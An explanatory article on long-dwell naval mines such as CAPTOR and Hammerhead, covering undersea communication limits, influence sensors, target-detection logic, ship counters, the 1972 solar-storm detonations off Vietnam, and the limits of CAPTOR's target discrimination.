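# Long-dwell undersea weapons that engage without communication

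## What these weapons are and why they must decide alone

A naval mine is an explosive or torpedo-carrying weapon that a navy leaves in the water to attack nearby vessels. The simplest kind explodes when a hull hits it. More elaborate mines can lie in place for months, measure the sound or magnetism of whatever passes, and attack only if the measurement fits criteria their owner loaded beforehand. The best-known example is CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that held a homing torpedo. Its successor, Hammerhead, is in production. The US Navy added $21.5 million to the contract in March 2026 for work due to finish in January 2027, according to Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026). With weapons like these, nobody approves the shot or watches the target at the moment of attack.

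### From the depot to the seabed

Specialist crews assemble a CAPTOR-type weapon in a depot. *Mine Warfare*, a 1996 manual shared by the US Marine Corps and Navy, says this takes under 48 hours for most American mines. Meanwhile, planners choose how strong a signal must be before the weapon reacts, how long it stays inert after laying, and how long it remains dangerous after that. They can start from a folder that staff officers prepared long before for that stretch of sea, with coordinates for the minefield, a list of priority targets and recommended settings for the mines.

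A submarine or an aircraft then carries the weapon out and releases it. The anchor sinks to the seabed and the buoyant case floats above it on a cable. The weapon cannot fire during the arming delay, a set period after laying that gives the minelayer time to get away. On American mines the delay commonly ranges from several minutes to a year. When it ends, the arming window opens, and from then on the weapon can fire at any time without returning to base for fuel or supplies. Marine growth, corrosion and a weakening battery slowly degrade it.

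If a submarine passes and the signal fits, the torpedo leaves its capsule to find and attack it. If no target comes, the weapon is sterilized at a preset time, or earlier if the battery runs low. Sterilization permanently disables the firing system but leaves the explosive where it is. The people who chose the settings play no part in either outcome, and may well have moved to other posts by then.

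### Mines, torpedoes and vehicles

Navies classify mines by what sets them off and by where they sit. A contact mine, the oldest kind, fires when a ship touches it. An influence mine reacts to a change that a passing vessel makes in the magnetic field, the sound in the water, the vibration of the seabed or the water pressure. It "decides" whether to fire only in the sense that its target detection device, which consists of sensors and logic, compares that change with criteria that planners set in advance. These criteria can be as crude as a single threshold or fine enough to distinguish a submarine from a freighter.

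A bottom mine rests on the seabed under its own weight. It can carry a large charge, but against surface ships it works best in less than about 200 feet of water, because the blast from a deeper mine may not do enough damage. A moored mine floats above the seabed in a buoyant case on a cable, but its need for buoyancy limits it to a smaller charge. To cover very deep water, a navy needs a weapon that travels the final distance to the target. A rising mine leaves its mooring and heads upward to the point where its circuits calculate that the target will be, with no homing device to correct its course. An encapsulated torpedo is a homing torpedo held in a moored or seabed container, which releases it when the container's sensors detect a suitable target. A single container can therefore cover far more water than the blast of a fixed charge.

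These categories overlap, and sources apply them inconsistently. The National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000) lists a Russian continental-shelf mine that computes a trajectory, as a rising mine does, and then fires a rocket that homes on the target. The Federation of American Scientists' *Underwater Weapons*, a course text on naval engineering, calls CAPTOR a bottom mine, although Navy doctrine lists it as moored. The broadest term is seabed effector, which covers any weapon or other payload placed on the seabed to act later, either autonomously or on command. In procurement language, an "effector" is the part that does the damage. Scott's *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*, for example, calls the torpedo inside Hammerhead a "kinetic effector".

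The National Research Council counted more than 50 countries with a naval mining capability in 2000, and more than 300 types of mine on offer. The count includes the crudest contact mines, so it doesn't show how many can classify a target. Marine Technology News reports that China has perhaps thirty variants, including encapsulated torpedoes and rocket-propelled rising mines.

A mine differs from a torpedo in that the crew lays it before they have a target, and they may never have one. A submarine crew that fires a torpedo ordinarily has a target already, and can keep steering some types through a thin wire. The two weapons can use identical hardware, as in the US Navy's submarine-launched mobile mine, a converted torpedo that travels to a preset spot, sinks, and then waits like any bottom mine.

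A roaming underwater vehicle is different again because it keeps moving, can come up to use a radio, and normally goes home. The distinction also matters legally, because warships have duties that a munition cannot have, such as searching for shipwrecked sailors after an engagement. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), leaves open whether an armed autonomous vehicle counts as a vessel or a weapon.

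### Why an operator often cannot reach the weapon

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves quickly. *Low-Complexity RSS-based Underwater Localization with Unknown Transmit Power* (2026) gives a loss of about 100 decibels per metre at 10 megahertz, an ordinary short-wave frequency, so a single metre of water leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. At Wi-Fi frequencies the loss is around 1,000 decibels per metre. Lower frequencies reach deeper, but penetration depth varies with the inverse square root of frequency, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), so reaching ten times deeper requires a frequency a hundred times lower. Very low frequency radio reaches several metres down, and extremely low frequency radio reaches hundreds of metres. The US Navy's extremely low frequency system used miles of cable on towers in Wisconsin and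 Michigan to send short coded messages, one way only, to submarines that trailed long antenna wires, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies*. The Navy discontinued the system in 2004, but Russia reportedly still runs one near Murmansk. An optical signal may travel only 10 to 20 metres in typical ocean water.

That leaves sound. At low frequencies it can carry a message tens or even hundreds of kilometres, but *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) puts data rates of kilobits per second at ranges of only a few kilometres. Sound is also slow, travelling at about 1,500 metres per second. An order to a weapon 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive and an acknowledgement takes another ten, with echoes from the surface and the bottom smearing both. Power is also limited. Omeke and colleagues give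 10 to 100 watts for an acoustic modem when transmitting and several watts when receiving, while the battery of a compact underwater sensor holds 10 to 100 watt-hours. A receiver left on continuously would drain such a battery in a day or two. A mine has room for a bigger battery, but it may have to last for months. Communication also risks exposure. *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that distant devices can detect the strong pulses of active sonar, and it treats every message between vehicles as a further chance of discovery. Receiving makes no noise, so a weapon could in principle take orders without revealing itself. But it could not confirm them silently, and the sender would have to transmit close enough to a secret minefield to risk drawing attention to it.

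### Choices made before the facts

Because the link is so poor, planners must decide beforehand which vessels count as targets, when the weapon becomes dangerous, and when it stops. Conditions can change after that. Suppose a navy lays a field in March against one enemy's submarines, with a window of six months. In May the two governments sign a ceasefire, and in June a neutral state sends a submarine of the same class through the area. The sensors can't detect the ceasefire or the submarine's neutrality, so the weapon still applies the test approved in March.

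The criteria can become outdated even if the political situation does not change. UNIDIR notes that operators never update the target signatures in a weapon like CAPTOR once it is in the water. A vessel's signature, the pattern of sound, magnetism or pressure by which it can be recognised, changes as its machinery wears and when shipyards refit it. New kinds of vessel, crewed and uncrewed, also go to sea after the weapon's signatures are set. UNIDIR is more concerned about how long such weapons can remain deployed. Autonomy makes possible what its paper calls "lay and wait" missions, which can last long enough for a government to change its objectives or for the war to end. UNIDIR asks how a commander could exercise responsibility over a weapon in that position, or even know that it still works as intended.

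UNIDIR then separates the question of whether communication under water is possible from whether a navy wants it. Engineers are making progress on the first question. The second is harder because a weapon that sends and receives little is hard to find, jam or take over. But this silence also removes mission updates and status reports, and with them the means of supervising the weapon. UNIDIR calls silence, the feature with the greatest military value, "ultimately the factor of greatest concern".

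UNIDIR's argument is structural, and it cites no case of a long-dwell weapon that attacked the wrong vessel because nobody could call it off. The argument still holds up well because it does not depend on the state of the technology. Even if a better modem made supervision possible, a navy that prized secrecy would have a reason to leave the modem off.

A defender of mines can argue that humans control these weapons in advance, by choosing where to lay them, what to set them against and for how long. On this view a minefield is more like a fence than a soldier. The argument is good for a field that a navy lays across an enemy harbour for two weeks of open war, because the planners' picture of who will pass is probably still right on the last day. It gets weaker with every month of dwell time and every neutral ship on the route. How much weaker depends on how well the sensors discriminate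 and whether the weapon reliably shuts itself down, two engineering matters that the argument takes for granted.

### Three designs

Designers deal with the problem in three broad ways. A useful way to compare them is by the state each leaves the weapon in if no message ever gets through.

The first design stays armed until a timer runs out. After an arming delay, the weapon can fire at any time until its preset life expires, and it needs no message at any point. In its handbook on the law of naval operations, the US Marine Corps (2022) calls weapons in this condition armed mines, meaning mines that detonate when "preset parameters (if any) are satisfied". The words "if any" mean that a mine can count as armed without having any preset parameters. CAPTOR belongs in this category. According to the 1996 manual, the United States had no controlled mines in its inventory, so all its other mines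 at the time belonged here too. If the war ends before the timer runs out, the weapon stays dangerous for the remaining time.

The second design, which the handbook calls a controllable mine, has no destructive capability until it receives some form of arming order. If the message fails, the mine stays harmless to passing ships, but the owner may be left without a minefield when it is needed. Navies have long avoided this communication problem by running a cable to the shore. The crew of the Danish MTP-19, a cable-controlled mine, can operate it from 12 kilometres away or more. People in a control station can track an approaching ship and fire when it comes within range, which is about as much supervision as a mine can have. But the cable ties these mines to the coast, and navies have traditionally used them in harbour approaches. Without a cable, the arming order may be the last contact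 anyone has with the mine. According to the handbook, a controllable mine becomes an armed mine once it receives that order, so from then on it presents the same difficulties as the first design.

The third is armed but can be recalled. The weapon can attack on its own criteria, but its owner keeps a link for switching it off. In 2000 the National Research Council described new designs of this sort, minefields that an operator could turn off to let ships pass and then turn on again. The handbook has no separate class for them and counts them as armed mines while they are switched on. In theory this is the most useful arrangement for a commander, because the weapon works unattended and can still be stopped when orders change. It also depends the most on the link, which has to work whenever orders change, perhaps after the receiver has spent months in salt water. If the recall fails, the weapon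 stays dangerous, and unless it can transmit an acknowledgement, its owner may believe it is safe. A timer is a sensible backstop, since a weapon that misses its recall will still expire on schedule.

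## How an undersea weapon senses a passing ship

An influence mine can sense a ship's magnetism, its noise, the vibration of the seabed or the drop in water pressure under the hull. Each influence fades with distance at its own rate, and other things in the sea can produce similar signals.

### Magnetism

A steel hull is a large, weak magnet. Some of its magnetism is permanent and the Earth's field induces the rest, so the total varies with the ship's heading and latitude. As the ship passes, it adds a small field to the Earth's, and a sensor on the seabed registers the change. Wooden and fibreglass hulls add very little, and the Federation of American Scientists course text treats ships built of these materials as the only ones immune to magnetic mines.

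From far enough away, a ship's field resembles that of a bar magnet, which physicists call a dipole. The textbook relation is:

B = k × m / r³

Here B is the strength of the ship's field at the sensor, m is the ship's magnetic moment (its strength as a magnet), r is the distance, and k is a factor that depends on the units and on the direction from the ship. Because r is cubed, doubling the distance leaves one eighth of the signal. A ship that produces 800 nanotesla at 50 metres would produce 100 nanotesla at 100 metres, 12.5 at 200 metres, and about 1.6 at 400 metres. The Earth's own field is roughly 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla.

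Magnetic sensing works only at short range because a ship's magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of distance. Doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive, which will also respond to background fluctuations one eighth the size. Within about a ship's length, where many bottom mines work, the field falls off more gently because the bow, stern and keel are at quite different distances from the sensor.

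The main natural source of false signals is the Earth's magnetic field, which fluctuates as electric currents shift high above the weather. During a magnetic storm, these fluctuations can look much like a ship's signal. Holmes (2006), in *Exploitation of a ship's magnetic field signatures*, also lists ocean waves and the sensor's own movement as sources of noise. Waves create noise because seawater conducts electricity, so its movement through the Earth's field generates small currents that produce their own magnetic fields.

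### Sound, vibration and pressure

A ship's propellers, engines and other machinery make noise, as does water flowing along its hull. An acoustic mine picks up this noise with a hydrophone, an underwater microphone, and its circuits respond to the sound's frequency, strength and duration. According to the 1996 US Marine Corps manual, some mechanisms can also transmit a signal and receive the echo from a target they have already detected.

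Sound carries much further than magnetism. In open water its pressure falls by about half when the distance doubles, and in shallow water it can fall more slowly because the surface and the bottom trap it. This range makes sound the natural choice for a weapon that sends a torpedo after its target. For a mine with a fixed charge, the range can be a problem, because the mine can detect ships far outside its blast radius. Loudness alone doesn't show how far away a ship is, because a loud tanker at a distance and a quiet trawler nearby can produce the same level at the hydrophone. Waves, rain, marine animals and other traffic add background noise, and a ship becomes undetectable once its noise falls far enough below that background.

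Some of the same noise passes into the seabed. A seismic mine detects it with a geophone, which measures the shaking of the mine's case. Small earthquakes or construction work can also shake the seabed, and soft sediment damps the vibration as it travels. Because the vibration begins as ship noise, a seismic sensor gives only limited confirmation of what a hydrophone has detected. The manual's four most common combinations of influences reflect this, since each includes magnetism and only one of the acoustic and seismic influences.

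A pressure sensor detects the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship. Water speeds up to get past the hull, which lowers its pressure and creates a patch of low pressure that travels under the ship. The drop grows roughly with the square of the ship's speed, so halving the speed cuts it to about a quarter, and a ship at anchor produces none. The patch extends only a short way below and around the hull, which limits pressure mines to fairly shallow water. Ocean swell also changes the pressure at the bottom, so navies use pressure sensors mainly in sheltered waters, and only together with another type of sensor.

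Ships also produce a weak electric current in seawater, because the hull and the propeller are made of different metals and act like a battery. American designers in the Second World War rejected this influence as less practical, along with gravity, light and cosmic rays, according to *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (Hartmann, 1975), a history by a former technical director of the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory. By 1996, the manual listed electric potential among the influences a mine could use.

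### From a signal to a decision

The target detection device uses these measurements to determine whether to fire. It generally applies a series of tests, although designs differ and simple mines skip most of them.

A mine that ran all its sensors and processing continuously would soon exhaust its battery. One low-power sensor therefore stays on, and the rest of the device sleeps until that sensor registers something above its threshold. This sensor has to err toward triggering, because the later stages never examine a ship that it misses.

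A combination mine then requires a second influence, and each sensor must receive its own kind of signal within a set period. Suppose that stray magnetic disturbances cross the threshold twice a day and stray noises ten times a day, independently, and that the two must fall within a minute of each other. A mine that relied on magnetism alone would probably go off on its first day. The two together would coincide by chance about once in 36 days, which is a large improvement but still far too often for a weapon meant to lie in place for six months. The calculation also assumes that the disturbances are independent, which is untrue of an acoustic and pressure pair when a gale raises both the noise and the swell.

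The signal must also change over time as a ship's would, rising, peaking and declining over a period that depends on the ship's length, speed and distance. According to Hartmann, the circuits in mines that American engineers designed during the Second World War could already pick out a signal's maximum, a minimum between two maxima, or a second maximum. Timing also affects damage. The National Research Council lists a British mine, Sea Urchin, that planners can program to detonate when the target is closest.

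Last, the logic accepts or rejects the contact. Hartmann lists the possible outcomes as "fire, wait, reject", and in 1975 he was already confident that mines could compute the difference between "a target, a fake, and the background". If the logic accepts the contact, it sets off the explosive or, in an encapsulated torpedo, releases the torpedo.

The 1996 manual describes the mechanism as checking for a valid target, "i.e., an enemy vessel of a given size". Size affects a ship's magnetism, noise and pressure, but the sensors can distinguish an enemy ship only if it happens to differ physically from everyone else's. Checking for a second influence is a good way to reject waves, storms and stray noises, which usually produce one signal without the other, but a neutral freighter produces both. Requiring sensors to agree can therefore make a mine much more reliable at detecting ships without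 improving its ability to tell enemy ships from others.

### The threshold

Every test in the chain has a threshold. If it is too high, the mine misses real targets, but if it is too low, the mine can fire at nothing or at a ship too far away for the blast to do much harm. Hartmann describes wartime designers looking for a sensitivity that would neither trigger the mine prematurely nor "require the ship to be unnecessarily close". Holmes sets out a strategy for choosing the best threshold for a magnetic mine.

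Lowering a sensor's threshold can cause many more false alarms for a small gain in range. In a simple model, a magnetic sensor makes one independent reading per second, or about 15.6 million in six months, and its background noise follows a bell curve. With the threshold at five standard deviations above the average, noise alone will cross it four or five times in that period. At four standard deviations, noise will cross it nearly 500 times, while the sensor's range, by the cube relation, will grow by about 8 percent.

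A weapon armed for six months has 26 times as many chances of a false detection from background noise as one armed for a week. The model also understates the risk because it assumes that noise follows a bell curve. Real magnetic noise comes in bursts, with long quiet stretches and occasional violent storms, so a threshold that looks safe after weeks of measurement may fail on a single day of heavy noise.

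Adding tests reduces false firings, but each test can also reject a real target. If a mine applies four tests, and each independently passes 95 percent of real targets, it will miss nearly one target in five. A navy that wants to frighten shipping out of a harbour can tolerate many misses, but one with only a few expensive weapons across a submarine route cannot, and will be tempted to loosen the tests.

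### Ship counters

Many influence mines have a ship counter, which makes the mine ignore a preset number of valid signals before it fires. On a setting of five, the mine counts four ships without firing. It is then "poised", in the manual's term, and fires at the next valid target. The counter is meant to frustrate minesweepers, which imitate a ship's influences to set mines off. When the mines have counters, one sweep with no explosions doesn't prove that a channel is clear.

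If ships arrive in random order, a mine's counter does not change the chance that the ship it hits is neutral. When 30 percent of the ships that satisfy the mine's criteria are neutral, the chance of hitting a neutral when it fires is 30 percent whether the counter is set to one, five or twelve, because a ship's place in the order is unrelated to its nationality. A higher setting does reduce the risk to all ships, since more traffic must pass before the mine can fire and its time may run out first.

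In practice, ships don't arrive in random order. A port might send out a minesweeper and a naval escort, then let three neutral freighters follow once the channel seems safe. If all five satisfy the criteria, a mine set to a count of one attacks the minesweeper, while a mine set to three, four or five attacks a freighter. The counter thus shifts the danger from the vessels looking for mines to those relying on them. It can also mislead a ship's master, who may watch four ships pass safely and conclude that the fifth will too.

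A false signal can also advance the counter if it passes the earlier tests, and the owner then cannot know how many counts remain. The manual describes an alternative, the probability actuator, which keeps the mine active for only a certain number of seconds in each period. A ship that crosses while the mine is inactive is safe, whoever owns it. The actuator makes the mine less predictable for minesweepers but does not protect neutrals any better.

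### From the needle to the thin film

The magnetic mine became a serious threat in 1939, when Germany began to lay mines that rested on the seabed and reacted to a ship's magnetic field. According to Hartmann, all offensive mines had been moored until then. The new mine needed no heavy anchor and could be dropped from an aircraft. Its sensor was a balanced magnetic needle that adjusted itself to the local field after laying and then moved when a ship disturbed that field. The sensor was delicate and expensive, and friction limited its sensitivity. In November 1939 the British found a mine that an aircraft had dropped by mistake on the flats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary, and took it apart. The Americans received a specimen in 1940 and copied it.

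As a defence, navies began to degauss their ships, using electric coils to cancel much of the hull's magnetism. American yards equipped nearly 13,000 ships with these coils during the war. To check the results, engineers had the ships pass over a small coil of wire on the seabed, and this measuring coil proved a better mine sensor than the needle. A coil produces a voltage only while the field through it is changing, so it does not respond to the Earth's steady field and needs no adjustment for its location. Its signal also has a shape that circuits can compare with a ship's.

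The coil responded to a change in its own position just as it did to a change in the field, so an induction mine swaying on a mooring would have fired itself. To prevent this, designers used three coils at right angles and added the squares of their outputs, which gives a measure of the total field whichever way the mine is pointing.

Later mines combined different kinds of sensing. The Germans introduced the "Oyster", which used pressure, against the Allied invasion of Europe in 1944. The United States had a mine that needed both pressure and magnetic signals to fire, but held it back until late in the war for fear that the enemy would learn how it worked. In the final campaign against Japan, American aircraft laid about 4,900 magnetic mines, 4,200 acoustic mines and 2,900 pressure mines.

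In the 1960s the Naval Ordnance Laboratory developed the thin-film magnetometer. Its core is an oscillator whose frequency shifts when a target changes the magnetic field. According to Hartmann, it cut the size and power needs of magnetic detection by a factor of at least ten. It also allowed navies to turn more kinds of munition into mines and to drop them without parachutes.

### August 1972

The mining soon spread beyond Haiphong. American aircraft dropped thousands of mines and 500-pound Mark 36 Destructors in the approaches to North Vietnam's smaller ports, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*. Many of the mines in the campaign reacted to changes in the magnetic field.

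On 4 August 1972 the crew of an American aircraft flying near a minefield off Hon La saw 20 to 25 explosions in about 30 seconds. They also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water nearby, which suggests that more mines had exploded shortly before. In *Massive Solar Eruptions 'Probably' Detonated Dozens of US Sea Mines in Vietnam*, Brett Carter of RMIT University in Australia explains that the Navy was puzzled because the mines' self-destruct timers still had at least 30 days to run.

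By 15 August the commander of the Pacific Fleet, Admiral Bernard Clarey, was asking whether the Sun could be responsible. Investigators visited scientists at the government's Space Environment Laboratory near Boulder, Colorado. The Navy concluded that there was "a high degree of probability" that solar activity had detonated the Destructors. The report stayed secret until about 1990, and space scientists largely overlooked it even then. Delores Knipp, an engineering professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, began looking into the episode after a colleague recalled naval officers and men in dark suits visiting his boss. She and three co-authors published the story in the journal *Space Weather* in October 2018, according to CU Boulder's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018).

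The physical side of the explanation is solid. Early on 4 August, universal time, a sunspot group produced a huge flare and threw a cloud of magnetised gas towards the Earth. The cloud arrived in 14.6 hours instead of the usual two or three days, probably because slower clouds from earlier flares had cleared its path. Tsurutani, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the August 1972 and March 1989 Space Weather Events*, call this the fastest such journey on record and give an average speed of about 2,900 kilometres per second. The shock struck the Earth's magnetic field at 20:54. It was nearly four in the morning on 5 August in Hanoi, so the reported date of the explosions fits this shock only if that date is also in universal time.

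A storm with a modest Dst index, the usual measure of strength, can still contain very abrupt magnetic changes. Dst is an hourly average that tracks the worldwide weakening of the field near the equator, whereas a magnetic mine reacts to changes over seconds or minutes. In this storm Dst reached only −125 nanotesla, compared with −383 in October 2003, and a similar index reached −710 in March 1989. Yet less than two hours after the shock arrived, a telephone cable between Illinois and Iowa failed, and engineers later estimated that the field there had been changing by about 700 nanotesla per minute. The change off Vietnam, much nearer the equator, may have been quite different.

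The timing of the explosions also points to the solar storm as their common cause. A ship's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a ship sets off nearby mines one after another. A solar storm changes the field across a whole stretch of sea at once, so mines with the same sensor and similar settings all receive much the same signal. Two dozen mines would be very unlikely to fail independently within half a minute.

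These accounts all go back to the Navy's investigation, so the evidence is less varied than their number suggests. Tsurutani and colleagues accept the explanation in a single sentence, citing Knipp's paper, and place the mines off South Vietnam, whereas the other accounts place them off North Vietnam. Carter is right to use "probably" in the title. Scientific American's *A Solar Storm Detonated U.S. Navy Mines During the Vietnam War* adds that the Navy then quickly began researching alternatives that the Sun would be less likely to set off.

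### Microprocessors and Quickstrike

Later mines use software for more of the decision. The National Research Council's 2000 survey includes two Italian seabed mines, the MR-80 and the MP-80, which use similar influences. The MP-80 adds microprocessors to distinguish targets from countermeasures. The MO-90, a Spanish moored mine, has a computer that planners program before laying. A programmable device can apply more complex tests than a fixed circuit, and a navy can revise them without building a new mine, but only while the mine is still within reach.

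The US Navy's Quickstrike series continues the Destructor's approach of making mines out of bombs. Seapower's *Latent Lethality* describes the Mk 62 and Mk 63 as shallow-water mines made by adding influence detection devices to ordinary 500-pound and 1,000-pound bombs. The larger Mk 65 has a purpose-built thin-walled case, a 2,000-pound warhead, and a device that senses magnetic, seismic and pressure influences.

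The mines in the series have different cases but share detection and classification mechanisms, according to the National Research Council. This simplifies supply and lets one improvement benefit every mine, but the mines can also share a weakness, as the Destructors off Hon La apparently did. Additional influences give some protection against that particular failure. If a Mk 65 requires its magnetic sensor to agree with either of the others, a solar storm alone should not fire it, because the storm does not shake the seabed or lower the water pressure. This requirement would not protect a neutral freighter, which does both as it passes.

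## How CAPTOR and similar weapons get from a sound to a torpedo launch

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", splits an attack between two machines. A moored container detects the sound of a vessel, checks whether the vessel is a suitable target, and opens if it is. The torpedo inside then has to find the vessel again with its own sonar.

Goodyear Aerospace won the production contract in 1972. That June, the US Navy applied for a patent on a weapon of this kind, and the logic below comes mainly from that patent, *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974). A patent covers what an inventor wants to protect, so the production weapon may have differed.

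### What the container tests

In Sondheimer's design, the container moors itself upright at a chosen depth and a timer runs. The timer switches on the sensors' power supply only when it finishes, so the weapon can't detect or attack a target during the arming delay.

The first sensor is passive and picks up sound from all directions. A filter weakens random background noise and noise from the surface while letting through the frequencies that man-made submerged objects produce. This is the design's first step in rejecting surface traffic, but it can't reject all of it, because freighters and submarines both have propellers and pumps, and some of their noise falls in the same frequencies.

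If the sound might come from a target, the container switches on an active sonar, which sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Keeping this sonar off until then saves the battery and avoids revealing the weapon. The sonar's directional beam favors submerged objects over those at the surface. This second check doesn't depend on a ship's noise, so it can rule out a freighter that got through the filter.

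The echo's delay gives the object's distance, which the weapon can't work out from loudness alone. A four-second delay means the object is about three kilometres away. The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size, although a submarine reflects much more sound from its side than from its bow.

Sondheimer calls the last test a "range and size gate". A contact passes only if its echo fits a target close enough for the torpedo's own sonar to acquire. When a contact passes, the container opens and releases the torpedo, then plays no further part in the attack.

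Other accounts leave out the active sonar. The VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page from a US Navy patrol squadron's association, describes a passive sonar that detects an enemy submarine and releases the torpedo. The production weapon may have dropped the active stage, or a short description may have omitted it. Sondheimer is good evidence for how the Navy's designers meant to solve the problem in 1972, but weaker evidence for what crews were laying in exercises a decade later. If CAPTOR relied on listening alone, it had to estimate distance from the submarine's sound, which is much harder than using active sonar.

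### What the torpedo does

The Mark 46 was a standard lightweight torpedo. According to FAS's *MK-46 Torpedo*, the Navy also used it as the warhead of ASROC, a rocket that carries a torpedo through the air towards a submarine. In CAPTOR the torpedo starts from a container instead, but it does much the same thing in the water. It searches in a winding or circular path, listens for the target or sends out its own sound pulses, and steers towards what it finds.

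The torpedo has to search because the target keeps moving. The VP-4 Association gives the torpedo a speed of at least 28 knots and a range of 8,000 yards, or about 7.3 kilometres. At 28 knots, it takes about three and a half minutes to cover three kilometres. In that time, a submarine travelling at 10 knots moves more than a kilometre and may well change course. The container's last measurement therefore gives the torpedo only a rough starting point for its search.

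If the torpedo loses its target, it can search again and make another attack until its fuel runs out, about eight and a half minutes after launch at the published speed and range. The empty container can't report the miss, so the minefield's owner may go on counting it as a working weapon.

The handover also creates a risk, because the torpedo searches for a submarine without repeating the container's tests. If the container accepts a Soviet submarine three kilometres away and a Swedish submarine is closer to the torpedo's path, the torpedo may home on the Swedish one. Surface ships are better protected at this stage if, as the VP-4 Association says, the torpedo is a modified version that attacks only submerged targets. A freighter that the container had wrongly accepted would then probably survive.

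### Whether CAPTOR recognised hostile submarines

Some descriptions say CAPTOR could do more than tell submarines from ships. The VP-4 Association writes that CAPTOR's detection system looked for hostile submarines, "ignoring surface craft and friendly submarine acoustic signatures". FAS says the sensor platform releases its torpedo on "a hostile contact". UNIDIR says operators never update the target signatures in a weapon like CAPTOR, which implies that such a weapon has target signatures.

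To recognise a hostile submarine, a mine must compare its sound with stored signatures. It could hold a list of hostile signatures and attack only submarines that match, or a list of friendly signatures and attack every submarine that doesn't match. A mine with a hostile list would miss a Soviet submarine that sounded different after a refit, while one with a friendly list might attack an American submarine with a damaged pump. A neutral submarine would be on neither list, so only the second kind of mine would attack it. The VP-4 Association's wording could describe either kind.

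The claims in Sondheimer's patent include no list, only tests of frequency, direction, distance and size, which a British submarine could pass as easily as a Soviet one of similar dimensions. This doesn't settle whether CAPTOR used a list, because the Navy applied for the patent seven years before CAPTOR entered service and would hardly have published its recordings of Soviet submarines or a method for using them.

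A second piece of evidence comes from *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001), a chapter in a National Research Council study of the Navy's mine warfare. The chapter reports a general perception within the Navy that mines' "relatively indiscriminate targeting" restricted American forces as much as an enemy's. This remark concerns mines in general, but CAPTOR was one of only three kinds the chapter lists in the American inventory. It would have been an obvious exception if it could reliably spare American submarines, yet the chapter doesn't mention any exceptions.

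The same chapter says new technology might make it possible to adjust a mine's "target signature parameters" by remote control as intelligence improves. Such a parameter could be a frequency band or a minimum signal strength rather than a library entry. Planners might choose a setting to suit Soviet submarines without giving the mine any means of recognising one. That setting would make some friendly submarines less likely to trigger the mine, and someone describing it briefly could easily write that the mine ignored them.

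The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that CAPTOR separated submerged contacts from surface ones. The VP-4 Association itself says that the weapon had enough computing power to tell ships from submarines, and Sondheimer shows how a design could do this. The claim about a library of signatures may be true, but it rests on short statements that describe no test and cite no technical document.

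The label "hostile" may also have depended more on a submarine's presence in the minefield than on what the sonar detected. If commanders order their own submarines to keep out of an area, they can treat any submarine there as an enemy. A friendly submarine's safety then depends on its captain having received the order and navigating accurately, and a neutral captain may not have received any order.

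### The planned barriers

The Navy wanted CAPTOR mainly for narrow stretches of ocean that Soviet submarines had to cross. The most important lay between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, on the route from the Soviet Northern Fleet's bases to the Atlantic. *The U.S. Sea Control Mission*, a 1977 Congressional Budget Office paper for the Senate Budget Committee, lists 125 attack submarines in that fleet, 47 of them nuclear-powered. In a war, these submarines would have tried to sink the convoys supplying Western Europe.

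American planners expected to stop enemy submarines gradually. Submarines leaving for the Atlantic would have to pass barriers, patrol aircraft and convoy escorts, and would face some of the same dangers on the way home to rearm. A barrier didn't have to be very effective at each crossing for this to work. If it sank one submarine in five each time, a force that crossed it five times would lose about two-thirds of its boats. A weapon with an unremarkable hit rate could therefore have been well worth buying.

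The Navy planned to use nuclear-powered attack submarines for the barrier task, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 60 would be needed worldwide. It added that fewer might be enough, because CAPTOR "may prove to be more cost/effective" in places such as the Greenland-Iceland-United Kingdom gap. One programme in the office's paper would have bought 25 attack submarines for $8.9 billion, or about $360 million each. A CAPTOR cost about $113,000 in fiscal year 1978, so the price of one submarine would have paid for roughly 3,000 mines.

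That comparison flatters the mine. A submarine can move to another area, report what it hears, fire more than once and come home for more torpedoes, whereas a mine barrier needs aircraft to lay it and fresh weapons to keep it going. The Congressional Budget Office noted that a P-3 patrol aircraft could carry six CAPTORs, but it doubted whether there were enough aircraft to spare for minelaying. The same P-3s were supposed to be searching the ocean for submarines. (The gap also raised the question of escalation, since Soviet missile submarines could use the same waters.)

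If each torpedo could reach 7.3 kilometres in every direction, a single line across a strait 300 kilometres wide would need at least 21 containers, or four P-3 loads. This assumes that every weapon works, that its sensors can detect a target as far away as its torpedo can run, and that the target stays still. Even then, each container holds only one torpedo, so the first launch would leave a gap for the next submarine. A barrier meant to last through months of war would need several lines, regular replacement, or both.

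### Cost, testing and retirement

CAPTOR entered service in 1979. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Navy needed more CAPTORs than it planned to buy (*Issues Identified in 21 Recently Published Major Weapon System Reports*, 1980).

In its summary, GAO is more critical of the engineering of several other weapons. It calls the reliability of the Army's XM-1 tank unproven, for example, and reports technical problems with two of the Navy's towed sonars. Its one-line finding on CAPTOR mentions only the quantity. This doesn't establish that CAPTOR worked well, because the summary omits the figures that would show whether the sequence of tests worked at sea, such as the hit rate, the failure rate and the number of torpedoes released at the wrong thing.

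The National Research Council noted in 2001 that the United States had attempted no significant mining since its 1972 campaign against North Vietnam, seven years before CAPTOR entered service. The public record therefore covers CAPTOR's design, purchase and storage, but not combat use. That is a weak basis for claiming either that it could discriminate well between targets or that it could not.

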